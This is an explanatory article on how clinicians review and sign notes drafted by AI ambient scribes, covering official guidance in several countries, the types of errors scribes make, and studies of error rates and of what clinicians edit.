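# How clinicians review AI-drafted clinical notes: passive signing, active verification and engagement with the record

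## How an AI-drafted note is made, reviewed and signed

An ambient scribe is software that records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts a clinical note from it. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and a language model turns the text into a note under the usual medical headings. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, and the signed note becomes part of the patient's medical record. Many doctors welcomed the software because typing notes took up much of their day and part of their evening. Health technology experts estimate that a third of American providers have access to a scribe, according to KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, and Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, provides scribes to more than 25,000 doctors, other practitioners and pharmacists. In July 2026, NHS England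 announced national support for adoption, starting with outpatient clinics, in a letter to hospital and regional leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026).

AI scribes make mistakes, and the clinician's reading of the draft is the main protection against those mistakes reaching the record. How well it protects depends partly on what the clinician can still check the draft against, and there is less of that as time passes after the visit.

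### From the conversation to the record

KFF Health News describes a fairly ordinary visit, Jeannine Urban's 30-minute checkup at a Penn Internal Medicine practice in Media, Pennsylvania. Her doctor, Dina Capalongo, did not type during the exam; an AI scribe took the notes. At the end, Capalongo showed Urban a summary with sections for her history, the physical exam, and the plan for her rheumatoid arthritis and hot flashes.

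In a visit like this, the scribe typically records on a phone once the patient has agreed aloud. The recording captures what people say but not what the doctor sees or feels, so Capalongo now speaks her findings as she examines people. When she listens to the carotid artery in the neck with a stethoscope, for example, she might say that she hears no "bruit", a murmur that can be a sign of diseased arteries. But Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a professor of colon and rectal surgery at the University of Minnesota, thinks a running commentary is insensitive when a patient is frightened, and records those findings after the visit. If she forgot, the findings would be missing from both the recording and the draft, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the omission and she would have to remember them herself.

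The next step produces a transcript, which largely preserves the words but loses most of the tone and hesitation. This loss matters more in some specialties than in others. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente quoted by HealthDay (2026), says he learns more from how manic patients speak than from what they say. Speech recognition also gets some words wrong. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warns of confusion between "medication" and "mediation", an example cited in *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026), an analysis of official guidance on scribes. Some products may also remove parts of the audio before transcribing it. Version 2 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* includes questions for buyers to ask suppliers, such as whether the product removes long silences or stretches that are not relevant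 to the interaction, and whether the clinician can see the transcript.

Then the language model writes the draft. It leaves out small talk but keeps a relative's recent cancer diagnosis if it bears on the patient's care. NHS England distinguishes extractive summaries, which take their content directly from the transcript, from abstractive ones, which combine information into new text. A reviewer can check an extracted sentence against a line in the transcript, but an abstracted sentence may draw on four remarks spread over twenty minutes, and the reviewer has to find all four to know whether it is right. Some products also add information from the patient's existing chart, so a statement with no basis in the conversation may still be correct, or it may repeat an old error from the chart.

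The clinician then reads the draft, and is best able to check it while the patient is still in the room. At that point the clinician has a fresh memory of the visit, the chart, the transcript if the product displays it, the audio if the system has kept it, and a patient who can answer questions. By the evening, the patient has gone and the clinician has had a dozen other conversations.

While reading the draft, the clinician can edit it by typing over the text, changing the template behind it or telling the software in ordinary language what to revise, depending on the product. Some edits have little to do with the scribe's mistakes. Patients talk about other people, for example, and NHS England asks clinicians to remove what they judge does not belong in the record, as they would with handwritten notes, in its March 2026 guidance on handling patient information, *Using AI-enabled ambient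 scribing products in health and care settings*. Suppliers may also see the corrections. HealthDay reports that Abridge, which makes Kaiser's scribe, told journalists it monitors clinicians' edits and star ratings after it releases a model.

Signing a draft often starts the deletion of the recording and transcript behind it. Once a professional has signed off the summary as accurate, NHS England lets organisations delete both, unless they need to keep them longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Guidance in the Canadian province of Manitoba sets retention at 30 days. In *AI scribes and BC privacy law*, British Columbia's privacy commissioner (OIPC BC) goes further and tells organisations to delete voice recordings after transcription. A clinician who reviews the draft after that deletion cannot check it against the audio. If the software misheard a drug name, the transcript repeats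 the error, and the clinician has only memory and the chart to check it against.

These rules are reasonable because a recording of a consultation is extremely private. But because of them, a colleague who doubts the note two months later usually has nothing to check it against.

AI-drafted text can also enter the record before a clinician signs it. Some scribes put visit information directly into the electronic record, as OIPC BC noted in January 2026. The law firm BLG (2026), which compares the rules in Ontario, British Columbia and Alberta, advises human review "before or soon after" entry. If the review comes after entry, another clinician can open the chart in the meantime and act on text that nobody has read.

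### Who depends on the note

The next clinician to treat the patient depends on the note. An emergency doctor or a specialist who has never met her learns from it which drugs she takes and what an earlier colleague ruled out. Hywel Dda, a Welsh health board, warned in a 2025 paper that an AI scribe can turn "does" into "does not". If the sentence is about whether a patient takes a blood thinner, that error could lead a surgeon to operate without stopping the drug. The clinician who signed the note depends on it too. A family doctor who sees someone every three months rereads the last note to recall where things stood, so an error in it misleads even the doctor best placed to notice it.

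In the United States the note also supports the bill. Insurers pay according to the work and diagnoses it records, and many scribes now suggest billing or clinical codes. KFF Health News reports that it is unclear whether the extra detail in scribes' notes, combined with software that optimises charges, will make visits more expensive. If a scribe records an examination that never happened, the note would support a charge for it. In a complaint or negligence claim, lawyers treat the note as evidence of what the clinician found and advised. Patients also read it, on a portal or in a letter, and in Britain they have a legal right to ask for inaccurate data to be corrected. Once the recording is gone, a patient who asks for a correction has to rely on memory to dispute the signed note.

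### Passive signing and active verification

Passive signing means signing a draft after little or no reading, or after reading it only for fluency. Active verification means checking the draft's claims and omissions against memory, the transcript, the recording or the chart before signing. These are two ends of a scale, and an invented case illustrates the difference.

A woman with rheumatoid arthritis comes in with stiff hands. She mentions in passing that she stopped one of her tablets a month ago because it upset her stomach. The doctor examines her, restarts the drug at a lower dose and asks her to come back in three months. The draft describes the stiffness and the examination correctly and gives the new dose. It leaves out that she had stopped the drug, and it ends with "follow up in two weeks". (Daniel Yang, who oversees AI at Kaiser Permanente, gives a follow-up in two weeks that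 the doctor never mentioned as an example of what scribes invent.)

A doctor can edit a draft note and still sign it passively. For example, a doctor with another patient waiting might scroll down the draft, see sensible text under every heading, reword one clumsy phrase and sign.

On a different day the same doctor stops at "two weeks", cannot remember saying it, searches the transcript and corrects it to three months. Seeing the new dose, the doctor checks the medication list in the chart, which shows the old dose, remembers why it changed, and adds the missing sentence about the stomach upset. This is active verification, and it catches an omission that reading for sense cannot, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The omission was the more serious of the two errors, because a later doctor who believed that the stiffness had come on despite regular treatment might well have moved the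 patient to a stronger drug.

Most reviews probably fall somewhere between passive signing and active verification, for instance when a clinician reads the plan carefully and skims the history. It is hard to tell from outside how thorough a review was, because an unchanged draft carries the same signature whether the clinician checked it fully and found nothing to correct or signed it without checking.

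### Engagement with the patient and engagement with the record

Urban said she had her doctor's full attention, which is the benefit of scribes that clinicians praise most. That attention is engagement with the patient, which means making eye contact, listening and following up a hesitation. Engagement with the record is the mental work of choosing what matters for the note, putting it in order, judging what it means and remembering it. A doctor who types during the visit does both at once, and often engages less with the patient as a result.

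The Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital physicians in Britain, objects to calling AI scribes transcription tools because they "identify, interpret and prioritise information" to produce a summary (Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*). That is much of what clinicians used to do while writing notes. A doctor who uses a scribe can therefore be more engaged with the patient and less engaged with the record during the same appointment, so better eye contact in a study is not evidence about the note.

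Clinicians also shift some of the documentation into the visit by saying aloud, in front of the patient, what the AI scribe should record. Capalongo's spoken findings are one example. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health, a professional body, notes that some practitioners speak "slower and clearer" so that the scribe picks up what they say.

### What the signature should guarantee

The Australasian Institute says the clinician must confirm that the content is "true, accurate, and complete". NHS England makes the user of the scribe responsible and accountable for the accuracy of whatever goes into the record. It also suggests ending letters with a statement that the text has been "reviewed by the health or care professional who takes responsibility for the content". Its suggested wording for the start of an appointment includes a promise to patients that the notes will be reviewed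 and edited, and a leaflet from North East London tells patients that the scribe "does not add anything directly" to their record.

The signature identifies who is responsible for the note, however little of it they read. It also signals to later readers that the content is right, but this is reliable only if the signer checked the note and the check worked. "Complete" is the hardest part of the Australasian formula to verify, because a clinician can judge whether a sentence is true by reading it but has to look elsewhere to find what is missing.

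### What official guidance asks of the reviewer

On 6 October 2026, Samuel Atiku, a researcher at Aston University, published the fullest survey of what regulators and health systems expect. Atiku collected 74 English-language official documents through targeted web searches and by following references, ending the search on 10 May 2026. Thirteen deal directly with AI scribes, and the other 61 cover related subjects, mostly medical-device rules and general public-sector policy on AI. Atiku read each document in full and sorted passages under 17 codes, such as consent, verification and training.

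One person did all the coding, so agreement between readers could not be measured. Atiku reviewed the 714 code assignments from the first pass and withdrew 344 because no passage in the document met the code's definition. Withdrawing nearly half suggests that a first reading can be quite loose, though the list of removals is published, so others can inspect the decisions. The screening excluded advice from membership bodies such as the British Medical Association because they have no regulatory authority over doctors, but that advice may well include practical tips on checking a draft. The study also covers only documents, so it cannot show whether anyone follows them.

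The scribe-specific documents agree that the clinician must check the draft, but few describe how. Some name the errors to look for. The Australian Commission, for example, warns that a scribe can "fabricate diagnosis" or omit treatment steps, and leaves responsibility for quality and accuracy with the clinician. But Atiku found that the standards do not specify whether the clinician should compare the draft with memory, the transcript, the audio or the patient's own confirmation. Few documents state how long a careful review takes or how a clinic should protect that time, and most do not specify what evidence of the review should remain.

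Atiku coined the term "drafting fiction" for this arrangement. Like a legal fiction, it is a convention that lets people act as if something were settled, and the term does not accuse anyone of deceit. Everyone treats the scribe's text as provisional until a clinician authenticates it, which lets the hospital reassure patients, keep its records in order and know whom to hold responsible. The convention works as long as clinicians really check the text before they sign it. If they sign in a hurry, its main effect is to make them liable for errors that the software introduced.

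Ontario's requirements go further than most. In January 2026 its Information and Privacy Commissioner told health organisations to review AI-generated content for accuracy before it enters the electronic record. If an AI scribe might file text before that review, the system must flag the text as unreviewed and prevent its disclosure until someone has verified it. A colleague can then see that a draft is unread, or cannot open it, whereas under guidance that states only the duty to review, an unread draft in the chart looks like any other note.

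The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) has since concluded that officials did not evaluate scribes adequately when they bought them. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, the auditor's remedies include a control that forces users to attest that they have reviewed the generated notes. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, describes the same recommendation as a confirmation before the note becomes final. An attestation leaves a trace, which a duty to review alone does not, but it proves only that somebody clicked. Flags and blocks have the same weakness, since signing clears them whether or not the clinician has read the note.

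Atiku's source is NHS England's April 2025 document, but the guidance has since changed. In its March 2026 guidance, NHS England tells clinicians to check the notes every time they use a scribe, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review". This acknowledges that review takes time, but doesn't specify how much or who will provide it. The only specific method given is that someone who understands the language may need to confirm the translation if the scribe has translated the consultation. Version 2 of the adoption guidance advises buyers to ask how long the supplier keeps audio and transcripts, and whether users can still consult the transcript after the summary is finished. These are the right questions for making active verification possible, but access to a transcript doesn't mean that clinicians will open it.

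On 29 July 2026 NHS England published version 3. The same day, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, ruled that a scribe intended solely to summarise a conversation is not a medical device. Version 2 had said that such products probably were. The ruling also gave the clinician's review more weight. The test in MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) is the manufacturer's intended purpose, but the example of an exempt summarising scribe specifies that the clinician reviews and corrects the summary before it is saved. One of the contrasting examples, a regulated product, files its transcripts without review, but it also orders tests on its own, so the example does not show that filing without review would be enough to make a scribe a device. In a joint letter that day, NHS England and the MHRA told hospital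 boards that users remain responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" the output, and asked the boards to consider automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Hospitals are again left to decide how much time the review needs.

### Whether accountability is enough

There is a good case for relying on the signature. The clinician heard the conversation, examined the patient and knows things that no microphone picked up. Once the recording is deleted, only the clinician and the patient can judge the note. The clinician also has a licence at stake, and the Medical Council of New Zealand stresses that registration "cannot be transferred" to an AI system. Doctors have long signed letters typed from dictation, and corrected templates and other people's drafts, without a regulator prescribing how to read them. Yang puts the argument simply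 in KFF Health News, saying that physicians review the technology because it is imperfect.

However, accountability gives clinicians a reason to look for errors but doesn't make the errors easier to see, so it works best on mistakes that are visible to someone who looks. A typist's slip usually is, because it leaves a misspelling or a sentence that makes no sense. A language model's errors come in fluent and clinically plausible prose, as Atiku points out, so the comparison with dictation is weaker than it seems. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, also warns that "humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time." Testers in South West England found errors in the summaries of every scribe they tried, and observed that accuracy shifted as suppliers updated their algorithms. A clinician who has learned which errors to expect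 from one version may therefore watch for the wrong ones in the next.

According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics of the MHRA ruling also say it leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products that nobody has trained them to assess. The Royal College of Physicians expects responsibility to fall more heavily on individual clinicians and hospitals now when a scribe omits something and a patient comes to harm. Clinicians in the United States have even less regulation to rely on when they sign. In the HealthDay article, Raj Ratwani, a researcher at the hospital group MedStar Health who studies how people work with technology, says no federal safeguard exists to vet scribe software.

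The objection seems to me only partly right. A signature is poor evidence that a note is accurate, because it looks the same whether or not the clinician checked the note. But that doesn't mean someone else should do the checking, since for most notes no one else can. A hospital can change how much time clinicians have between patients, whether they have access to the transcript, and how long the recording is kept. Boyer can mostly ignore his scribe for now, but he fears that managers will count on the expected time savings and book more patients, leaving him with more notes to correct and less time to correct them.

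## Errors the reviewer has to find

The time needed to review a draft depends on what is wrong with it. A clinician can spot a body temperature of 13.7°C at a glance, but has to remember the conversation or check the transcript to notice that the diagnosis is missing.

Researchers usually classify scribe errors by what the software did. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) uses four classes. An omission leaves out key information, such as which ear the doctor examined. An addition puts in something inappropriate or irrelevant, including fabrications. A wrong output is an incorrect statement. Irrelevant or misplaced text is technically correct but doesn't belong in the note or in that part of it. These classes help developers fix the software, but a reviewer also needs to know what to check the draft against and whether careful reading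 will be enough.

### What a reader needs to catch an error

Some errors are visible in the text. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes (A, B and C) and found several such errors. Where a patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C wrote "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. It also recorded a home temperature reading of 37°C as an impossible 13.7°C. In another note, it attributed a grandmother's breast cancer to the patient's mother, which contradicted the family history elsewhere in the same note.

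A physical examination recorded for a telephone consultation is an equally obvious error, provided the reader knows it was a telephone call. Scribes B and C both made this error. On one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but could not, and Scribe C still wrote an examination section describing the rash. The clinician who made the call should catch this, but a dermatologist who opens the signed note a month later may not, and could rely on a description of skin that no doctor had examined.

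Many other errors look plausible, and a reviewer can find them only by comparing the draft with memory or a source. One clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but Scribe B's note gave 500 mg up to four times a day, which is half the dose but still an ordinary prescription. Scribe C replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet, and a doctor might well prescribe either for itchy skin. It also recorded that a patient denied swelling and redness, when the patient had reported inflamed knees and the examination had confirmed the inflammation. In another consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and Scribe C recorded that the current clinician had discussed them.

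Even the transcript can mislead a reviewer who consults it quickly. In one consultation the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace. Scribe A's note included "Thumb spica applied". Searching the transcript for "thumb spica" would seem to confirm the note, because the correction appears only in the next line. Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into the published classifications. All 11 of their findings of this kind come from that one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors, so they show that scribes can record a retracted treatment as given, but not how often this happens.

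Sometimes the source itself has a gap or an error. In a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That entry could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack. The clinician can't correct it from the recording or the transcript, so they have to remember the answer or ask the patient again.

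Errors are harder still to find in notes from interpreted visits. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), a study of simulated encounters, two AI scribes carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors into the note. Of the 10 errors in the interpreter's version of what the patient said, they carried over 8 and 10. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language understands only the interpreter's version, so the doctor's memory would match the incorrect note.

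Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors to identify, because the clinician has to recall the missing detail rather than just recognize that a statement is wrong. They did not test this, but Fox and colleagues have limited evidence on the effort involved. In their study, an independent clinician checked 16 possible errors with the note and transcript available. Items that the clinician could settle from the note and a quoted piece of evidence took less than 90 seconds. The slowest, a missing diagnosis that required reading the whole transcript, took nearly 14 minutes. One item proves little, but this clinician knew what was supposed to be missing, whereas a doctor signing an ordinary draft doesn't know whether anything is missing.

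Omissions can also be dangerous. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played 14 simulated visits to five scribes, and two clinicians rated the harm each error could do. Nine of the 13 errors they rated as potentially severe or fatal involved omissions. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The only error rated as potentially fatal combined a wrong statement with an omission. The doctor planned to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis immediately, and named an antibiotic and its dose. A free scribe's note listed admission as something to consider and antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection, with no drug or dose.

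### The August 2026 census

Fox and colleagues wanted to count the errors different products made on the same consultations, which is impractical with real patients. Of their 142 consultations, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors playing the patients and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of these they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C received replayed audio. Scribe A received transcripts and produced each note in two formats, which brought the total to 565 notes.

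Claude Opus 5, a language model, then searched every note in 12 passes. Eleven looked for a known type of error, such as a wrong dose or a reversed negation, and the twelfth looked for anything else. The passes produced 13,678 candidate errors, which were cut to 5,898 using the model's own ratings of their importance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, a model from another developer, then read the full note and transcript for each remaining candidate, with instructions to refute it if they defensibly could. A third model decided when the two disagreed, and 618 candidates remained. Because several passes often caught the same mistake, the authors estimate that the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors.

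Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one verified error. The share falls to 24.8% if we exclude invented patient identities and calendar dates that a scribe had worked out from words like "yesterday". This adjustment matters because the researchers gave the products no patient record. In a clinic, the record would usually supply the patient's name and sex, and a scribe that knows the date of the visit can reasonably work out when "yesterday" was. Neither figure is the rate to expect in a clinic, though, because a record might also prevent other errors or introduce new ones.

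The planted details don't seem to have inflated the overall error rate. Verified errors appeared in 18.3% of notes from the scenarios with planted details, against 43.4% of notes from the acted British consultations, so the overall rate would be higher without the authors' own scenarios. It also depends on the mix of consultations. The rates for the three products were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but the authors decline to rank them, partly because Scribe A worked from transcripts rather than audio.

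The largest group of findings, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medication. In 22 consultations, Scribe A left out the diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient, and it did so in both of its note formats. Scribes B and C recorded examinations in ten consultations where none took place. All three products recorded plans as already carried out, such as a heart tracing that the patient still had to book. Fox and colleagues advise clinicians to read these parts of a draft closely before signing, along with the patient's name and sex where the record doesn't supply them. This is sensible advice about where scribes go wrong, but it may not match where doctors miss errors, which the study couldn't measure because nobody in it signed a note.

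Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidates the models had accepted. One, a physician and co-author, upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and the other, who was independent, upheld 12 of 12. They also judged genuine all 13 candidates in the samples that the models had rated important and then refuted. The verified errors are therefore probably real, but the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items overall, and clinicians may tend to agree with any error they are shown. If they were right about the 13, the census left out many real errors.

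Other limitations also call for caution. The same model proposed the candidates and made up half of the panel that judged them, although it was the stricter half and refuted about nine in ten. The authors ran the whole process once, so they don't know how much a second run would differ. They work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They have released their prompts and all 618 findings with evidence from the transcripts, but not the notes or the product names, so nobody else can recalculate the figures for each scribe.

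### Why published error rates disagree

Almost any error rate for scribes depends on what the reviewer counts as an error, and Fox and colleagues measured how much. They compared Claude Opus 5's judgements of 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of their notes under two instructions. Under the strict instruction, taken from the census, the model had to reject candidates that were paraphrases, justified inferences or clinically immaterial, and any it was uncertain about. Under the lenient one, it had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the problem was minor.

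Given the same notes and transcripts, the model accepted 9.3% of the candidate errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one accepted error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Text under the wrong heading illustrates how this happens. The census panel accepted only 4.3% of these candidates in the sample, while the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5%. Such text is seldom false, but many doctors would still want to move it.

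The share of notes found to contain errors also depends on which model reviews them. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5. "One note in three" could therefore have been "more than half" with a different model.

Human reviewers don't provide a fixed standard either. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, who asked ten clinicians whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a buyer compares two vendors' error rates, the difference may therefore come from the reviewers who judged the errors.

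This also helps explain the wide disagreement about omissions. Biro and colleagues had medical residents and researchers read out 11 scripts based on real visits. The residents then looked for errors in the 44 drafts and found 127 across 31 of them. Anderson and colleagues compared each note with a list of key facts that experts had prepared in advance. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) did the same in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, an early test in which they gave transcripts to a general chatbot rather than a deployed scribe.

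| Study | How reviewers identified errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | Checklist of expected facts | 86.3% |
| Biro and colleagues, product A | Residents reviewed drafts of scripts they had read aloud | 83% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Checklist of expected facts | 76.3% |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | Residents reviewed drafts of scripts they had read aloud | 54% |
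| Fox and colleagues | AI models tried to refute each candidate | 23.1% |

A checklist probably favours omissions, because every expected fact missing from the note counts as an error, while a grader has to look beyond the list to notice an invented fact. The census favours errors that a model can confirm by checking the text, such as a dose that doesn't match the transcript. Whether a missing fact belonged in the note is a matter of judgement. The panel accepted 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabrications and only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. If the acceptance rates had been equal, omissions would have been the largest class in the census.

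GPT-5.5, one of the two models on the panel, re-read 40 of the rejected omissions to see why they had failed. It attributed most of the rejections to judgements that the fact was immaterial or that this kind of note didn't need it. In a quarter of cases, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Under the strict standard, that fact counts as recorded, but a doctor who checks the allergy section may miss an allergy mentioned only in the history.

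The products also account for some of the spread. The two scribes that Biro and colleagues tested differ by 29 percentage points, even though the same people reviewed both. The studies' results are also closer when they count in the same way. In the census, 15.4% of notes had at least one verified omission. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions in 18% of the drafts that physicians rated in a pilot at the University of California, Davis. The 23.1% is therefore poor evidence that newer scribes leave less out.

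A good overall rating does not rule out omissions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care, and evaluators rated every product's notes good or excellent but found omissions in notes from all six. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated checkers are much worse at detecting missing content than added or altered content, so finding omissions remains largely the clinician's job.

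Clinicians can learn to expect some of a scribe's errors, such as Scribe A's missing diagnoses, but many are less predictable. Anderson and colleagues tested five scribes, and all five got the same key fact right only 35.8% of the time. When Kernberg and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 the same transcript three times, an average of 53% of the facts were correct in all three notes. The software in these tests dates from 2025 or earlier, and current products may be more consistent. Still, a doctor who has read twenty good drafts from a scribe can't assume that any errors in the next one will be in the usual places.

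### Whether clinicians' own notes are better

An error rate for AI scribes doesn't show whether they make records worse, since clinicians also forget things and write down things nobody said. The census has no clinician-written notes for comparison. Two larger studies do, and their results are rather different from each other.

Ashok Reddy and colleagues had 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, write notes from audio recordings of five standardised primary care visits (UW Medicine, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). Thirty raters, who did not know who or what had written each note, scored the notes out of 50 on a modified PDQI-9, a form for judging documentation on qualities such as accuracy and organisation. The human notes scored higher in all five cases (HealthDay, 2026).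 The gap was widest in a case of acute low back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points and the AI notes 20.3. Across the cases, the AI notes trailed most on thoroughness, by 1.23 points out of five.

People and software worked from the same recordings, so the comparison is good evidence that the human note takers made better use of them. But the clinicians were writing up somebody else's visit from a recording, whereas a doctor who writes notes at the end of a clinic has examined the patient, has no recording and may have forgotten much of what was said. The scores also don't count errors, so they don't show how many false statements or omissions a reviewer should expect. The rating form can be unreliable too. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 220 emergency department notes in which two sets of ratings on the original PDQI-9 had a correlation of only 0.07. Averaging over thirty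 raters removes some of that noise, and the human notes scored higher in every case.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared drafts from Suki, a commercial scribe, with physicians' notes for 97 real visits in five specialties. Most of the paper's authors have worked for Suki. The physicians wrote their notes from the recording and transcript, and two reviewers from the same specialty rated each pair blind. The reviewers reported fabrications in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. They rated the AI notes slightly less accurate and much wordier, but more thorough. They preferred the AI notes in 47% of comparisons and the physicians' notes in 39%.

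The 20% figure is a reminder that zero is the wrong baseline, but it depends on the reviewers' standard as much as any census figure does. Reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about fabrication, so a trivial invention counted the same as a dangerous one. The difference of 11 percentage points is more informative than either figure alone, because the same reviewers judged both kinds of note. However, it applies only to one product in October 2024. In each specialty, one physician wrote all the comparison notes, so a particularly good or careless writer could shift the result.

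Neither that physician nor the others had attended the visits they wrote up. In an earlier preprint, Palm and colleagues said that the treating physician, working without time pressure, would probably have written a considerably better note. The published article does not include this in its limitations. But time pressure is normal in a clinic, so even that note would not be the right comparison for most doctors.

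A small outpatient trial used a better comparison, notes that clinicians wrote in their ordinary work. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, evaluators scored 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 points out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate. With only 18 pairs, this is weak evidence, but it agrees with Palm and colleagues' findings on both accuracy and thoroughness. Reddy and colleagues, however, found thoroughness to be the scribes' greatest weakness. Differences in products, cases or note takers could explain the disagreement.

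The raters in the two larger studies saw AI drafts that no clinician had corrected, so their results describe the notes that reach the reviewer rather than those that enter the record. On the available evidence, an AI scribe may well write a fuller note than a hurried doctor and still invent things more often. A doctor who signs that fuller note has more statements to check, and can't assume that it includes the one important fact from the visit.

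## How much clinicians change and how long they spend

Hospitals can measure part of the review from stored data. The software keeps both the draft and the signed note, so an analyst can count the words that changed, and the electronic record logs how long the clinician had the note open. These measures are inexpensive to collect and can cover thousands of visits. But they capture only what the clinician did with the keyboard and mouse, and much of checking a draft is reading and remembering.

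### The UC Davis pilot

The pilot by Taylor and colleagues at UC Davis looked at both the errors in drafts and the edits to them. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians, mostly in family practice or internal medicine, used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes. The project team asked each physician to rate 20 drafts on a short online form. The form covered omissions, fabrications, bias and "accidental inclusions", meaning real information from the visit that the draft misstated or attributed to the wrong person. Physicians scored each problem from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

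The physicians rated 356 drafts. They found omissions in 64 (18%), fabrications in 41 (11.5%), accidental inclusions in 33 (9.3%) and bias in 4 (1.1%). They scored most of the errors between 1 and 3, including a 2 for a mention of an anxiety drug that belonged to the patient's spouse. But 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that scored 4 or 5, which meant a risk of serious harm. One told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. (The 5.3% is from the published article, and the preprint gives a different figure.) At that rate, a doctor who signs 20 drafts a day would see about one draft with a serious error each day.

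The physicians judged drafts from their own visits, a median of 3.9 hours after the recording ended. They could not report a missing remark that they had forgotten, so the true number of omissions may be higher.

The figures on editing come from a different set of notes. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply data on individual notes for only 960 of the 7,545, although the article's abstract describes those 960 as all the notes. The vendor also supplied an average for each physician over the whole pilot, but some physicians were missing.

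| What Taylor and colleagues measured | Based on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a potentially serious error | 356 drafts rated by the physicians | 19 (5.3%) |
| Words changed per note | 960 notes with vendor data | Median 9.0%, middle half 2.5% to 21.9% |
| Notes with no edits | The same 960 notes | 143 (14.9%) |
| Average share of words changed, by physician | Physicians with vendor data | 1.9% to 69.3% |

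Taylor and colleagues do not report how the physicians edited the drafts they rated. The physicians presumably corrected the serious errors they had just noted on the form. It is unknown whether similar errors in the other 7,189 drafts were corrected.

To get the 9.0% figure, the vendor counted every word that a physician added, replaced or deleted, and divided the total by the number of words in the final note. A doctor who adds a 30-word paragraph to a 300-word draft therefore scores 9.1%, almost exactly the median, without changing any of the scribe's words.

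Heavy editing was not associated with bad drafts in the small samples available. The otolaryngologists (ear, nose and throat doctors) changed a median of 34.4% of the words in 21 notes, about four times as much as the family doctors. Yet they gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated. Across all specialties, physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, but left only 14.9% of notes unedited. If the two samples are comparable, physicians edited more than half of all drafts without finding anything they would report as an error.

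### What clinicians change

Most of the detailed evidence on what these edits contain comes from one research group at the University of California, Irvine, so its studies are not independent. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with signed notes from 200 visits with 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used two commercial scribes. Eight coders divided the changes into 713 edits, each covering one or more neighbouring sentences, and labelled what each edit affected.

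Forty percent of the edits affected tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. An edit could fall into more than one category. Far fewer swapped everyday words for medical ones or the reverse (7.2%), or changed abbreviations (4.5%). In one example, the clinician changed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 mg. In another, the clinician replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle, with a suspected drug rash after a negative blood test.

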